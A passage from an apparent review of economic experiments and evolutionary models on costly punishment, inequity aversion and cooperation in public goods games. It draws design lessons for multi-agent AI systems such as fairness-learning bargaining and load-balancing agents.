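This correlation doesn't prove that punishing made people poor, because a player with an uncooperative partner earns less and also has more reason to punish. The result for average earnings is stronger evidence because it compares sessions with and without the option to punish, but it may not apply to larger groups. In a pair, withdrawing cooperation affects only the person who defected, whereas a player who stops contributing to a group's project also hurts everyone who has been contributing. Punishment points are more useful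 in a group than in a pair because they let players target one person.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether punishment raises earnings when groups last longer. Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that fixed groups played for 50 periods and that the option to punish increased both cooperation and earnings. Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, quotes Gächter's explanation that "punishment just works as a threat" once free riders know that punishers are present. The group then keeps the benefit of high contributions while spending little on enforcement. Cooperation was less secure at the end. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that some people tried free riding then, while others punished with impunity. Gächter replied that real relationships rarely have a known last round.

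Two objections limit what can be concluded from the 50-period result. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that its players had only a restricted set of punishment strategies. If people can find out who punished them, they may retaliate, and the resulting feud could use up whatever a credible threat of punishment saves. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) object that the usual experiment gives everyone a fresh endowment each period, regardless of how badly they did in the last one. In their example, hunters punish a companion for not doing his share, and both he and they are weaker for the next day's hunt. They then catch less, eat less and become weaker still. Because people punish most at the beginning, this kind of damage has the longest time to grow. Artificial agents would face the same problem if their fines came out of the computing time or money they needed for their work.

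### Fining the people who contribute

A longer game helps only if punishment falls mainly on free riders. Herrmann and colleagues examined whether it does by running the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and usually did not know each other. They played ten periods in fixed groups with punishment and ten without. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities:

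| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Boston contributed almost twice as much as students in Muscat when they could punish each other, but slightly less when they could not. A general unwillingness to cooperate in Muscat therefore does not explain the gap. In five of the 16 cities, including the last three in the table, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. In those three, average contributions were slightly lower with punishment, so the groups gained nothing from what students spent on it.

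Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, with only modest differences between cities. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, differed greatly. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities students punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. The rank correlation across the cities was −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

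Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of contributors. In the pooled data from all the cities, students who had received more punishment in one period punished contributors more in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Fining a free rider could therefore lead to a fine on someone who had contributed and punished no one. Free riders also have less incentive to start contributing if they may still be punished when they do.

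Other motives are possible. Some players may want to finish ahead of everyone else, and a punishment point that costs 1 token and removes 3 helps them do so whoever the target is. Some may resent a generous player for making them look bad, or punish anyone who departs from what the majority does. Others may be trying to get a moderate contributor to give more, in which case the term "antisocial" would be unfair. Fehr and Gächter's student participants also occasionally punished high contributors, and the reasons they gave in a questionnaire included mistakes and revenge.

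Herrmann and colleagues compared the cities' results with information about their countries. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. It also varied with several other differences between societies, including how collectivist they are. With only 16 groups of students, it is impossible to tell which of these differences matters, or whether the cause is something else. The results do show that the same rules can produce very different outcomes in different populations, so evidence from Boston or Zurich alone is not a safe basis for a general theory.

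### Varying fourteen features at once

By the late 2000s, researchers had found that punishment made groups richer in some experiments and poorer in others. The experiments differed in length, group size, cost of punishment and much else, so researchers could not tell which differences were responsible by comparing the results. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the public goods game within a single programme of experiments. Groups of 2 to 20 players played 1 to 30 rounds. Some could talk in a chat window, see what others had earned or pay to reward each other. The cost of punishment, its severity and the return on contributions also varied.

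Every combination of features had two versions, identical except that only one allowed punishment. The 7,100 people recruited online played under 360 conditions and made 147,618 decisions. The researchers used a first wave of games to look for patterns and a second to check them. They ran most conditions in the first wave only once, and each condition in the second wave 8 to 12 times.

They call their welfare scale, which runs from 0 for no contributions to 1 for full cooperation, normalized efficiency:

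normalized efficiency = (*E* − *E*₀) / (*E*₁ − *E*₀),

where *E* is the group's actual earnings after the costs of punishment, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are its earnings at the two ends of the scale, with no punishments or rewards. Dividing earnings by the maximum would not allow a fair comparison between games. A group that contributes nothing earns half the maximum if the game doubles contributions but only a quarter if the game quadruples them, although the two groups cooperated equally little. Normalized efficiency gives both a score of 0. The score can fall below 0 if people punish without contributing, and can exceed 1 if they reward each other.

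| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, without and with punishment | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, without and with punishment | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| *p*-value for the change in efficiency | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Largest loss and gain across settings | −44%, +43% | −44%, +29% |

Punishment increased contributions but, on average, reduced welfare. In a game without punishment or rewards, normalized efficiency equals the share of tokens that the group contributes, so a group that contributes 80% would score 0.80. The groups with punishment in the first wave scored only 0.63. They gained 0.07 from higher contributions and lost 0.17 to fines and the cost of imposing them, but these figures are approximate because some of the games also allowed rewards.

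These groups also had less to gain from punishment than Fehr and Gächter's, because they contributed almost three-quarters of their tokens without it, whereas the students in Zurich contributed between a fifth and two-fifths.

In the second wave, the average loss was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also averaged over settings they had sampled to cover the range of possible games. No real organisation faces an even mixture of these, so someone deciding whether to allow punishment needs to know its effect in their own setting.

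The effect of punishment varied between settings. In one condition in the second wave, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, while in another it increased efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81. The most extreme of 20 estimates usually exaggerate the true range, because they are extreme partly by chance. The researchers estimated that about 37% of the variation between conditions reflected real differences and the rest was due to chance. Punishment therefore helps in some settings and harms in others, though probably by less than these two examples imply.

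### Why talking matters

Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict how well groups with punishment would do in the second wave. Its inputs were the features of each game and the efficiency of comparable groups without punishment. To measure how much the model relied on each feature, they randomly shuffled that feature's values among the games and checked how much the prediction error increased. Shuffling whether players could talk increased the error by 60%. The next most important feature, whether tokens started in the common fund or in the players' own accounts, increased it by 18%.

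The researchers suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects before anyone gets punished, and lets players coordinate their fines so that three people do not each punish the same offender. Both explanations are plausible, but the shuffling test measures only how useful communication is for prediction, not how people used it. Talking also helps groups cooperate without punishment. The model partly accounts for this by including the efficiency of groups that could not punish, but the extra benefit could still come from something other than better punishment.

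Alsobay and colleagues compared games of different lengths and found that longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. In the Zurich experiment, earnings under punishment improved over ten periods even though players could interact only through their contributions and points, but Fehr and Gächter were following the same groups through a game, not comparing games of different lengths. The result from Alsobay and colleagues is a reason not to assume that time alone will make punishment more effective. It does not refute the 50-period experiment, because none of their games lasted more than 30 rounds.

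The severity of a fine relative to its cost hardly improved the model's predictions, which is surprising because this ratio determines how much of the group's earnings punishment destroys. A harsher fine may deter more free riders but also cost the group more each time someone uses it, and the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also say their model may have missed a real effect.

Fifty-three academics and 500 members of the public made the same predictions. On average, neither group did much better than always guessing the first wave's average, and none of the 553 people beat the model. Experience with the subject apparently helped little in judging how several features would combine.

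### Punishment outside the laboratory

Critics of these experiments object that people seldom pay to punish strangers in everyday life. In the laboratory, participants can punish a free rider cheaply and anonymously, and they have almost no other way to respond. Outside it, people can complain, warn others, leave the group or go to the authorities. They may also fear that the offender will retaliate. On this view, the experiments show what people do when they are given a way to punish, but not how they normally keep cooperation going.

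Fehr and Gächter think that punishment of free riders is important in real life, and they cite the ostracism of strike breakers during the British miners' strike of 1984. Mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate them, expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. Whole communities imposed this punishment on people they knew, so it hardly resembles one person paying to fine a stranger. The motorists of 1979 are a closer match, since they acted alone and had nothing to gain later, but their fights do not suggest that punishment improves welfare.

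A better reply to the objection is that if punishment works as a threat, as Gächter says it did in the longer game, it should be rare where it is most successful. The fact that people seldom see it would then not be evidence against it. But punishment would be equally rare if nobody were willing to do it. We could distinguish these explanations by removing the possibility of punishment and seeing whether cooperation collapses. Fehr and Gächter did this in the laboratory and contributions fell at once, but it is difficult to find a real community that has lost the ability to punish while everything else stayed the same. So far, the experiments establish that people are willing to punish and that this can sustain contributions, but how much everyday cooperation depends on it remains an open question.

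### What a designer can use

An engineer can avoid some of the failures in these experiments more easily than a human group can. One rule could forbid an agent from fining anyone who contributed at least as much as the agent did, which would rule out antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues define it. Another could cap the total fine for each offence, so that several agents don't each punish the same shortfall in full. Fines could also increase with the size of the shortfall, as they did in Zurich, so that an offender always has a reason to contribute a little more.

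Rules like these depend on knowing who contributed what. In most of these experiments, the computer reported every contribution exactly. When players received unreliable information, punishment increased contributions only modestly and reduced earnings, and people kept punishing throughout the game. The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment also each started with 20 tokens, so a low contribution was a reasonably good sign of free riding. Agents with different abilities would need a standard for how much each of them ought to contribute, or they would punish the least able.

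The results on communication suggest that agents should be able to state and agree on such a standard before they enforce it. Tests would have to show whether this helps machines as much as it helps people, and whether punishment benefits a particular system at all. Because experts predicted the effects of punishment so badly, a designer would do better to copy Alsobay and colleagues' method, run the system with and without punishment, and compare welfare as well as contributions.

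The human side of the mechanism is harder to copy. People arrive at the laboratory with ideas about fairness, and they often take a fine as a sign that others disapprove. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a fine may work better where it makes people ashamed. An artificial agent may respond to the same fine by contributing more, hiding what it contributes or avoiding whoever imposed it, depending on its design or training.

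Students punished contributors least in countries with a strong rule of law, and the researchers conclude that informal punishment may work best alongside formal enforcement and is not a replacement for it. If they are right, agents that police each other might still need a central controller to deal with those that punish the wrong targets.

These experiments also did not test how players would react to a fine from a machine, the case that matters most for agents working among people. The players knew they were dealing with other people, and some of them still took revenge on those they suspected of punishing them.

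## Models of how fairness and punishment keep cooperation going

In the reshuffled groups, people paid to punish players even though those players' later contributions would go to somebody else. Economists have tried to explain why people do this, and evolutionary theorists have tried to explain how the habit survived when people without it kept more for themselves. Engineers can use their models to work out how strong a dislike of inequality has to be, how many group members need it, and how much punishment can cost before cooperation collapses.

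### A formula for the dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people are selfish, while others also care how their earnings compare with those of the people they are playing with. They give each player *i* a utility, a number that measures how much the player likes an outcome:

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *αᵢ* / (*n* − 1) · Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − *βᵢ* / (*n* − 1) · Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0),

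where *xᵢ* is the player's own earnings, *n* is the number of players and each sum runs over the other players *j*. In words, utility is what the player earns, minus *α* times the average shortfall against the others, minus *β* times the average lead over them. So *α* measures disadvantageous inequity aversion and *β* measures advantageous inequity aversion. Both are zero for a selfish player.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* never exceeds *α*, because people who ranked possible outcomes in an earlier experiment disliked being behind more than being ahead. They also keep *β* below 1, since a player with a *β* of 1 would throw away a dollar to stop being a dollar ahead. They put no upper limit on *α*. In a two-player game, someone with an *α* of 4 would give up $1 to reduce a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25.

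In the four-player game, a free rider among three contributors earns 44 tokens while each contributor earns 24. The free rider is 20 tokens ahead of each of the others, so its utility is 44 − 20*β*. Contributing would leave all four players with 32 tokens and no inequality, so the free rider prefers to contribute if *β* is at least 0.6. In general, *a* + *β* must be at least 1, where *a* is the return to each player on a contributed token, here 0.4.

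A player like this contributes only if the others do. Suppose one of the four is selfish and contributes nothing. A contributor who also stops earns 36 tokens instead of 24 and is no longer behind the free rider, but is 20 tokens ahead of each of the two remaining contributors. The change in utility is 12 + 20*α*/3 − 40*β*/3, which is always positive because *β* is below 1 and no greater than *α*. The other two then have even more reason to stop. One selfish player can therefore end cooperation among three people who care about fairness, and they stop sooner if they strongly dislike being behind.

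Experiments without punishment broadly fit this prediction. Fehr and Schmidt collected results from 12 sets of experiments with 1,042 people, 73% of whom contributed nothing in the last period.

### How many punishers a group needs

Players can now spend one token to remove three from another player. If one contributor does this to the free rider, the gap between them shrinks by two tokens, but the punisher falls one token behind each of the two contributors who did not punish. The punisher's total shortfall is unchanged, but they have one token less. Punishing alone therefore leaves a contributor worse off, however large *α* is.

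If all three contributors punish, they don't fall behind one another. Each spends 2.5 tokens, the free rider loses 22.5, and all four players end up with 21.5. A punisher who spent one token less would keep that token, but would end up 2 tokens behind the free rider and 1 token ahead of each of the other punishers. That punisher's utility would change by 1 − 2*α*/3 − 2*β*/3, which is a loss if *α* + *β* is greater than 1.5. A selfish player who foresees the punishment contributes from the start to end up with 32 tokens instead of 21.5, so nobody has to spend tokens on punishment.

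Fehr and Schmidt's general condition gives the same result. If *n*′ players are willing to punish and each token removed costs them *c*, every one of them must satisfy

*c* < *α* / [(*n* − 1)(1 + *α*) − (*n*′ − 1)(*α* + *β*)].

Setting *c* to 1/3, *n* to 4 and *n*′ to 3 gives *α* + *β* > 1.5. The punishers also need a *β* of at least 0.6, or they would not contribute in the first place. For players with a *β* of exactly 0.6, the condition requires these values of *α*:

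| Contributors who punish | 1 token removes 3 | 1 token removes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | No value is enough | More than 1.5 |
| Two | More than 2.4 | More than 0.8 |
| Three | More than 0.9 | Any value the model allows |

Fehr and Schmidt write that one person who cares enough about inequality can make everyone contribute. This is true when each token spent on punishment takes five from the person punished, which is roughly the rate for most punishment in the Zurich experiment, but not when it takes three.

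To test the model, Fehr and Schmidt used ultimatum games to estimate how common each value of *α* and *β* is. By their estimate, 30% of people have an *α* of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4, and those with an *α* of 1 or more also have a *β* of 0.6. A randomly drawn group of four would then meet the conditions for full cooperation 61% of the time. They call this roughly consistent with the Zurich results, in which about 80% of students in fixed groups contributed everything in the last period.

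The same calculation at the one-for-three price gives only about 20%. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment used that price and reshuffled the groups, yet contributions still rose from trial to trial. Either the estimates of *α* and *β* are too low, or people have reasons to punish that the formula leaves out, such as anger at the offence itself.

The formula also fails in the dictator game. It predicts that a dictator will give away either half the money or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that a nonlinear version of the formula would fix this without changing their other results. Players who enjoy being ahead of others are a harder problem for the formula. Fehr and Schmidt say that such people clearly exist but have almost no effect in these games. That claim fits poorly with the antisocial punishment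 that Herrmann and colleagues later found in several cities.

Even when the conditions hold, the model does not guarantee cooperation. The same four players could all contribute 20 tokens, 10 tokens or none, and no player would gain by being the only one to change. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on 20 because it is the most profitable outcome that treats everyone alike. Artificial agents might not find that outcome obvious, which is another reason to let them agree on a standard before they enforce it.

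### The second-order free rider

Suppose that only two of the three contributors punish. Each has to spend 4 tokens to bring the free rider's earnings down to their own, which leaves the two punishers and the free rider with 20 tokens each. The contributor who did not punish keeps 24. If people tend to copy whoever earns most, or if those who earn most raise more children, contributors who leave punishment to others will gradually replace the punishers. Once too few punishers remain, free riders will again earn more than contributors.

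Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators can exploit by leaving the punishing to others. The group could also punish these second-order free riders, but someone has to take on that burden, and members who refuse become free riders one level further up.

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found a solution in a difference between the cost of contributing and the cost of punishing. In an invented example with a group of 100 people, contributing costs each person 12 tokens, as in the four-player game. Each punisher also spends 1 token on every free rider, and each of those free riders loses 3.

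| Free riders in the group | Cost of contributing | Extra cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 50 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 |

With five or more punishers in the group, a free rider saves 12 tokens but loses at least 15 to punishment, so free riding declines. Punishers then have fewer people to punish, and they earn almost as much as contributors who never punish. This leaves those contributors with little advantage that would let them replace the punishers.

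That small advantage could still make punishers rarer over many generations, but competition between groups counteracts this. A group that has lost its punishers returns to free riding, earns less and becomes more likely to break up or adopt a successful neighbour's customs. This pressure is weak because groups fail much less often than individuals copy one another, but it can still preserve punishers because it has to offset only a small disadvantage. Without punishment, it would have to offset the full 12 tokens that every contributor loses in every period. Earlier models suggested that it could do this only in small groups, whereas Boyd and colleagues' mechanism can also work in large ones.

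The mechanism has limits. If people or customs move too freely between groups, the groups become alike and competition between them can no longer favor the more cooperative ones. If punishers have to monitor others constantly, monitoring reduces their payoffs even after free riders disappear. Punishers also continue to lose out when they mistake contributors for free riders and fine them.

Punishment is also hard to start when punishers are rare. In the invented group, a lone punisher among 99 free riders would spend 99 tokens and deter nobody, because each free rider would lose 3 tokens but save 12 by free riding. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) note in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that people often punish free riders together, and do so when it is worthwhile, while earlier models had each punisher act independently. Punishers who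 wait until enough others are ready avoid the losses of acting alone. Coordination helps for much the same reason as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, where three people will punish together although none of them would do so alone.

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed a similar game through successive generations of participants. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent. At 2 cents, they dipped for three or four generations and then recovered, but at 5 cents they had fallen to a low level by the ninth generation. In one of the 1-cent series, punishment became rare after eight generations, as Boyd and colleagues' argument would imply if free riders had also become rare. These are only a few series, but they suggest that whether cooperation lasts depends on the cost of punishing.

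### Explanations that do not need competing groups

Some researchers doubt that the second-order problem is as serious as these models suggest. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) shows that in many games with fixed groups, punishing is in a player's own interest, so no second-order dilemma arises. In its four-player example, a contributor who spends 5 tokens to reform a free rider gets 8 back in every later round. The other two contributors gain just as much without paying, but the punisher still makes a profit.

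An agent able to plan ahead might discover this kind of punishment without any special trait. Henrich and Boyd report that when punishing benefits the individual punisher, punishers can become more common at first but cannot exceed a modest share of the population. Once a group has enough of them to deter free riders, an additional punisher gains nothing from punishing and ends up worse off.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) argues that a group needs only a modest amount of punishment. Most models have punishers fine every free rider every time, which becomes very expensive in a large group. In this simulation, each member instead punishes with some probability. In a group of 25, a probability of 10% gives about a 90% chance that somebody will punish a given free rider, and cooperation reached almost 95%. The result depends on one punisher being enough to change a free rider's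 behaviour. At the one-for-three price, a lone punisher would have to spend more than 4 tokens to outweigh the 12 that a free rider gains.

Another proposal lets people stay out of the common project. *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, a post by the blogger Dienekes (2005), reproduces an abstract describing James Fowler's model, in which altruistic punishers can enter a population of contributors, free riders and non-participants and always come to dominate it. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) combines this option with competition between groups. Engineers could give agents the same freedom to leave a bad group, but only if the agents have somewhere else to go and nobody depends on them to stay.

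### A simulation that starts without punishers

None of these evolutionary models gives its agents a dislike of inequality. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, combined evolution with such a dislike in a simulation of four-player groups. Every agent began by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Each had a propensity to punish, *k*. When another member contributed less than it did, the agent spent *k* tokens on punishment for each token of the difference, and each token spent took three from the member punished. Agents that ran out of wealth died, and newcomers inherited the average traits of the survivors in their group.

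The agents changed *k* by small random amounts whenever they were dissatisfied. Hetzer and Sornette created five populations that differed in what counted as dissatisfaction, ran each for a million periods and compared the results with data from Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups:

| Agents change *k* when they... | Punishment that evolved |
|---|---|
| earn less than they need to consume | Weak |
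| earn noticeably more or less than the others | Depended on the tolerance, but never matched people's |
| earn too much or too little for what they contributed | Much stronger than people's |
| earn less than the others | Much stronger than people's |
| earn no more than the others despite contributing at least as much | Close to people's |

A dislike of being worse off was therefore enough to produce altruistic punishment, without any dislike of being better off. Agents in the last row also judged earnings relative to contributions, as people often do when they call an outcome unfair. Their most common value of *k* was about 0.2, and the spread of their values did not differ significantly from that in the human data.

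These results don't show that inequity aversion itself evolves, because Hetzer and Sornette gave every agent in a population the same fixed aversion and let only contributions and the propensity to punish, *k*, change. The aversion also has a smaller role in their simulation than in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. It determines only when an agent tries a different value of *k*, while chance and selection determine how *k* changes. Since *k* starts at zero and cannot be negative, the first changes can only increase it. The close match is impressive for a simple model, but another rule for when agents try new values might match equally well.

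A *k* of 0.2 makes sense as a deterrent. A player who withholds one token saves 0.6 but is fined 3*k* by each member who contributed more. If only one member contributed more, the fine cancels the saving when *k* is 0.2. In the simulation, cooperation jumped from almost nothing to a high level at about this value. At higher values, agents spent less on punishment because the threat of it was usually enough.

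The same value is too high if the aim is equality. In the example with one free rider, three contributors with a *k* of 0.2 would each spend 4 tokens on punishment. The free rider would be left with 8 tokens and each punisher with 20, although spending 2.5 tokens each would have left everyone with the same number. People may punish to make offenders suffer, or each may spend too much because they choose at the same time and can't see what the others are spending.

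### Punishment can enforce almost anything

Boyd and Richerson (1992) argue in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can allow any behavior to evolve, not only cooperation. If punishment leaves people worse off for breaking a rule than for following it, they will follow the rule whether or not it does any good.

Fining people who refuse to punish solves the second-order problem, but it sustains a wasteful rule just as well as a useful one. For example, suppose four people receive 20 tokens each, have no common project and follow a rule that everyone must destroy 5 tokens per round. Each member spends 1 token to take 3 from anyone who breaks the rule, and does the same to anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. A person who keeps the 5 tokens loses 9 in fines. A person who refuses to punish saves 1 token and loses at least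 6. No one can gain by changing alone, so everyone obeys and keeps 15 tokens instead of 20.

A dislike of inequality would help only against rules that treat members unequally, so it offers no protection here, where everyone destroys the same amount. Competition between groups might eventually remove wasteful rules, since groups that follow them earn less. But it would, if anything, favour rules that benefit a group at the expense of outsiders, such as an agreement to keep prices high.

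So even if the first two of the four claims behind the engineering proposal are true, a designer cannot infer from them which behaviour a group of punishers will support.

### Emotions as commitments

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that most evolutionary models study the wrong games. Kinship and repeated meetings do not easily explain what is special about humans, because members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups and do not meet more often. Selection between groups also has a weakness, because a group's success does less to spread a cooperative habit when it comes at the expense of neighbouring groups that share the habit.

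One possible explanation for why people refuse unfair offers comes from games in which one person moves before another, such as the ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide. A responder who would accept anything can expect $1. If the proposer knows that the responder will angrily refuse anything below $4, the selfish choice is to offer $4 and keep $6. Refusing an offer always costs the responder money, but a responder who is known to refuse low offers can earn more. This explanation goes back to the economist Robert Frank, who argued that moral emotions commit people to acts that would otherwise be irrational.

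Fehr and Schmidt's *α* can act as this kind of commitment. In their model, a responder with an *α* of 1 refuses offers of less than a third of the money, and one with an *α* of 4 refuses offers of less than 44%. A selfish proposer who knows the responder's *α* offers just enough to avoid a refusal. The responder's dislike of inequality therefore earns them more money overall, even though they lose money whenever they refuse an offer.

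Commitment can work without repeated meetings or competing groups, but others must be able to tell who is committed. A proposer who doesn't know that the responder has a temper makes the $1 offer, and the responder refuses it and gets nothing. People can show their commitment through reputation and visible emotion. Programs could publish their rules, but other agents would need some assurance that the programs followed them.

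Akdeniz and van Veelen also warn that commitment does not always serve the common good. It can help in games of trust, where people known to be honest attract partners. In the ultimatum game, it only wins one player a larger share of the same $10, and if the proposer has also committed to offering no more than $2, both players get nothing. The researchers see this as a strength of the theory, because it explains people's vengefulness as well as their honesty.

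### Selected traits and installed traits

A designer can give every agent in a system the same willingness to punish from the start, without waiting for the trait to evolve. This avoids the difficulty of being the first punisher and, as long as nobody changes the agents, prevents second-order free riders from gradually spreading.

This freedom also means that nothing has tested the trait. Selection removes settings that do badly in a particular environment, but an installed setting stays until somebody notices the problem. Small errors can matter: at the one-for-three price, three agents with an *α* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.6 would not punish a selfish newcomer, and cooperation would collapse. With an *α* of 1 they would punish, and the newcomer would have a reason to contribute. A designer could choose a much higher *α* to be safe, but those agents would also spend more freely on punishment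 when they misread someone's contribution.

Traits built into agents can also come under selection later. Ahmed and Karlapalem (2014), in *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated agents that always cooperated or always defected and tended to avoid partners whose accumulated earnings differed from their own. Their sensitivity to these differences could evolve. Cooperators who avoided unequal partners played mostly with one another, prospered and spread until nearly every agent cooperated. The most sensitive agents then missed profitable games by turning down harmless partners, so more tolerant agents slowly replaced them, and defectors returned. In one run, average sensitivity fell from 4.2 to 0.3 over 400 generations, and the share of cooperators fell from 84% to 8%.

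Cooperation recovered when mutation produced sensitive cooperators again, and it was much more stable when agents could play only with their neighbours on a grid. It disappeared in both versions once the cost of cooperating reached half its benefit. Ahmed and Karlapalem's agents avoid partners instead of fining them, but punishment can be lost in the same way, because a trait that has eliminated free riders no longer brings its owner any visible benefit.

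Engineers would recreate this process if they regularly replaced the lowest-earning agents with copies of the highest-earning ones, or kept training agents to increase their own rewards. It could also happen without any training if different companies run the agents in a shared system, because each company saves money by switching off its own agent's willingness to punish while relying on everyone else's. The designer would then face the second-order problem among the owners too.

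## Simulated agents given an aversion to inequality

In the early 2000s, researchers began giving learning agents a preference for equal payoffs. The first problems they studied were simpler than the public goods game because no agent could gain by exploiting the others' cooperation.

### Taking turns on shared machines

Nowé and colleagues worked on games in which players compete but the group does only as well as its poorest member. Suppose that two programs each have to send a job to a fast or a slow processor, with these invented payoffs for the first and second program:

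| | Second uses fast | Second uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First uses fast | 3, 3 | 10, 4 |
| First uses slow | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

Each program does best alone on the fast processor, but they slow each other down if they share it. If one uses the fast processor, the other does best on the slow one. Neither then gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. There are two such equilibria, and in each the program on the fast processor gets 10 and the other gets 4. In a third equilibrium, the programs choose at random. Each uses the fast processor eight times in nine, and they collide so often that both average about 3.8.

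In *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*, Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001) built agents that learn to equalise their payoffs. The agents play one equilibrium for a while and then switch to the other, so in this example both would average 7. In *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing*, Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé (2003) applied the idea to sharing out computing jobs. Jobs arrived at random and took varying times to finish, so agents learned the results of their choices only after a delay. They still learned to take turns by occasionally telling each other how well they were doing. When jobs were small, they found a good balance without communicating.

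"Homo egualis" describes someone with the preferences in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but these early designs relied more on the idea than on the formula itself. De Jong and colleagues describe a related system from 2007 in which agents never calculated the formula. Agents that were doing well temporarily gave up their best action so that the others could catch up.

Taking turns solves a coordination problem, which is easier than a social dilemma. If a program used the fast processor during the other program's turn, its own payoff would fall from 4 to 3, whereas a free rider in the four-player public goods game gains 12 tokens. The load-balancing work shows that engineers can build a useful concern for equality into agents, but it does not test whether those agents would still cooperate when they could gain by cheating.

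### Bargaining agents that can refuse

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) put Fehr and Schmidt's formula into learning agents meant to bargain with people or on their behalf.

Each agent learned how much to demand from a sum of 100. It kept a bell curve over possible demands and tried two of them in every round, one at the centre of the curve and one drawn from it at random. The formula converted the resulting payoffs into utilities. If the random demand gave a higher utility than the central one, the centre of the curve moved towards the random demand, and otherwise the centre moved away from it. The curve narrowed as the agent settled on a demand.

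All agents had an *α* of 0.6, and all but one of the experiments used a *β* of 0.3. De Jong and colleagues report these average shares in the ultimatum game:

| Agents | *β* | Could the last agent refuse? | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | No | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 41 / 41 / 18 |

The first two rows follow from the formula. A proposer that already has more than half the money gets 1 − 2*β* in utility from each extra unit it keeps. That is 0.4 when *β* is 0.3, so the proposer keeps everything, and −0.4 when *β* is 0.7, so it keeps only half. In the third row, the responder refuses any share below *α*/(1 + 2*α*), or 27.3% of the money, and the proposer learns to offer about that much.

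The proposers' dislike of being ahead (*β* = 0.3) produced no sharing by itself, so they shared only because the other agent could refuse. In the three-agent game, two learning agents took their portions first and left the last agent with close to 15.8, the least it would accept. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, call such agents "just fair enough". This may suit a client who wants a good deal, but the weakest party gets little more than the minimum it will tolerate.

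Agents also had trouble learning from the formula. A proposer's utility rises with its demand until the responder refuses, then drops to zero. Near this drop, the standard learning rule made such large adjustments that the centre of the curve could jump to about a million. In a second game, agents named their demands simultaneously and got nothing if the demands totalled more than 100. With the standard rule, two agents never kept to an acceptable agreement for all 10,000 rounds. They always did so after the researchers limited the size of each adjustment and added a push towards lower demands whenever both attempts failed. That push gives the agents part of the answer. Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes which outcomes people prefer, but an engineer also has to help agents find them.

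People do not always consider equal shares fair. De Jong and colleagues asked 50 staff and students where a shop robot should wait between two pickup points, A and B, if 60% of customers wanted the item at A. Waiting at A would minimise the average delay, but 45 people chose a place between A and the midpoint. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the midpoint because it treats the two groups of customers as equals. The researchers adjusted the formula by dividing each group's payoff by a priority, 0.6 for A's customers and 0.4 for B's, before comparing the payoffs. The adjusted formula predicts a spot three-tenths of the way from A to B, which was the most common choice. Somebody would have to set these priorities in an artificial system, and the model assumes that they are accurate and that every agent knows them.

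### Punishment in a network of learners

De Jong and Tuyls turned to the public goods game because many systems include agents from other designers, which may not be built to value fairness. A designer could tell every agent to maximise a measure of the group's welfare, but this works only if they all follow the instruction. Punishment gives even selfish agents a reason to contribute.

The simulations placed up to 500 agents in a network where a few agents had many links and most had few. In each round, a randomly chosen agent played a public goods game with one of its neighbours. Each contributed between 0 and 10 tokens, and they split 1.5 times the total equally. An agent got back 0.75 for each token it contributed, so it gained 0.25 by keeping the token instead.

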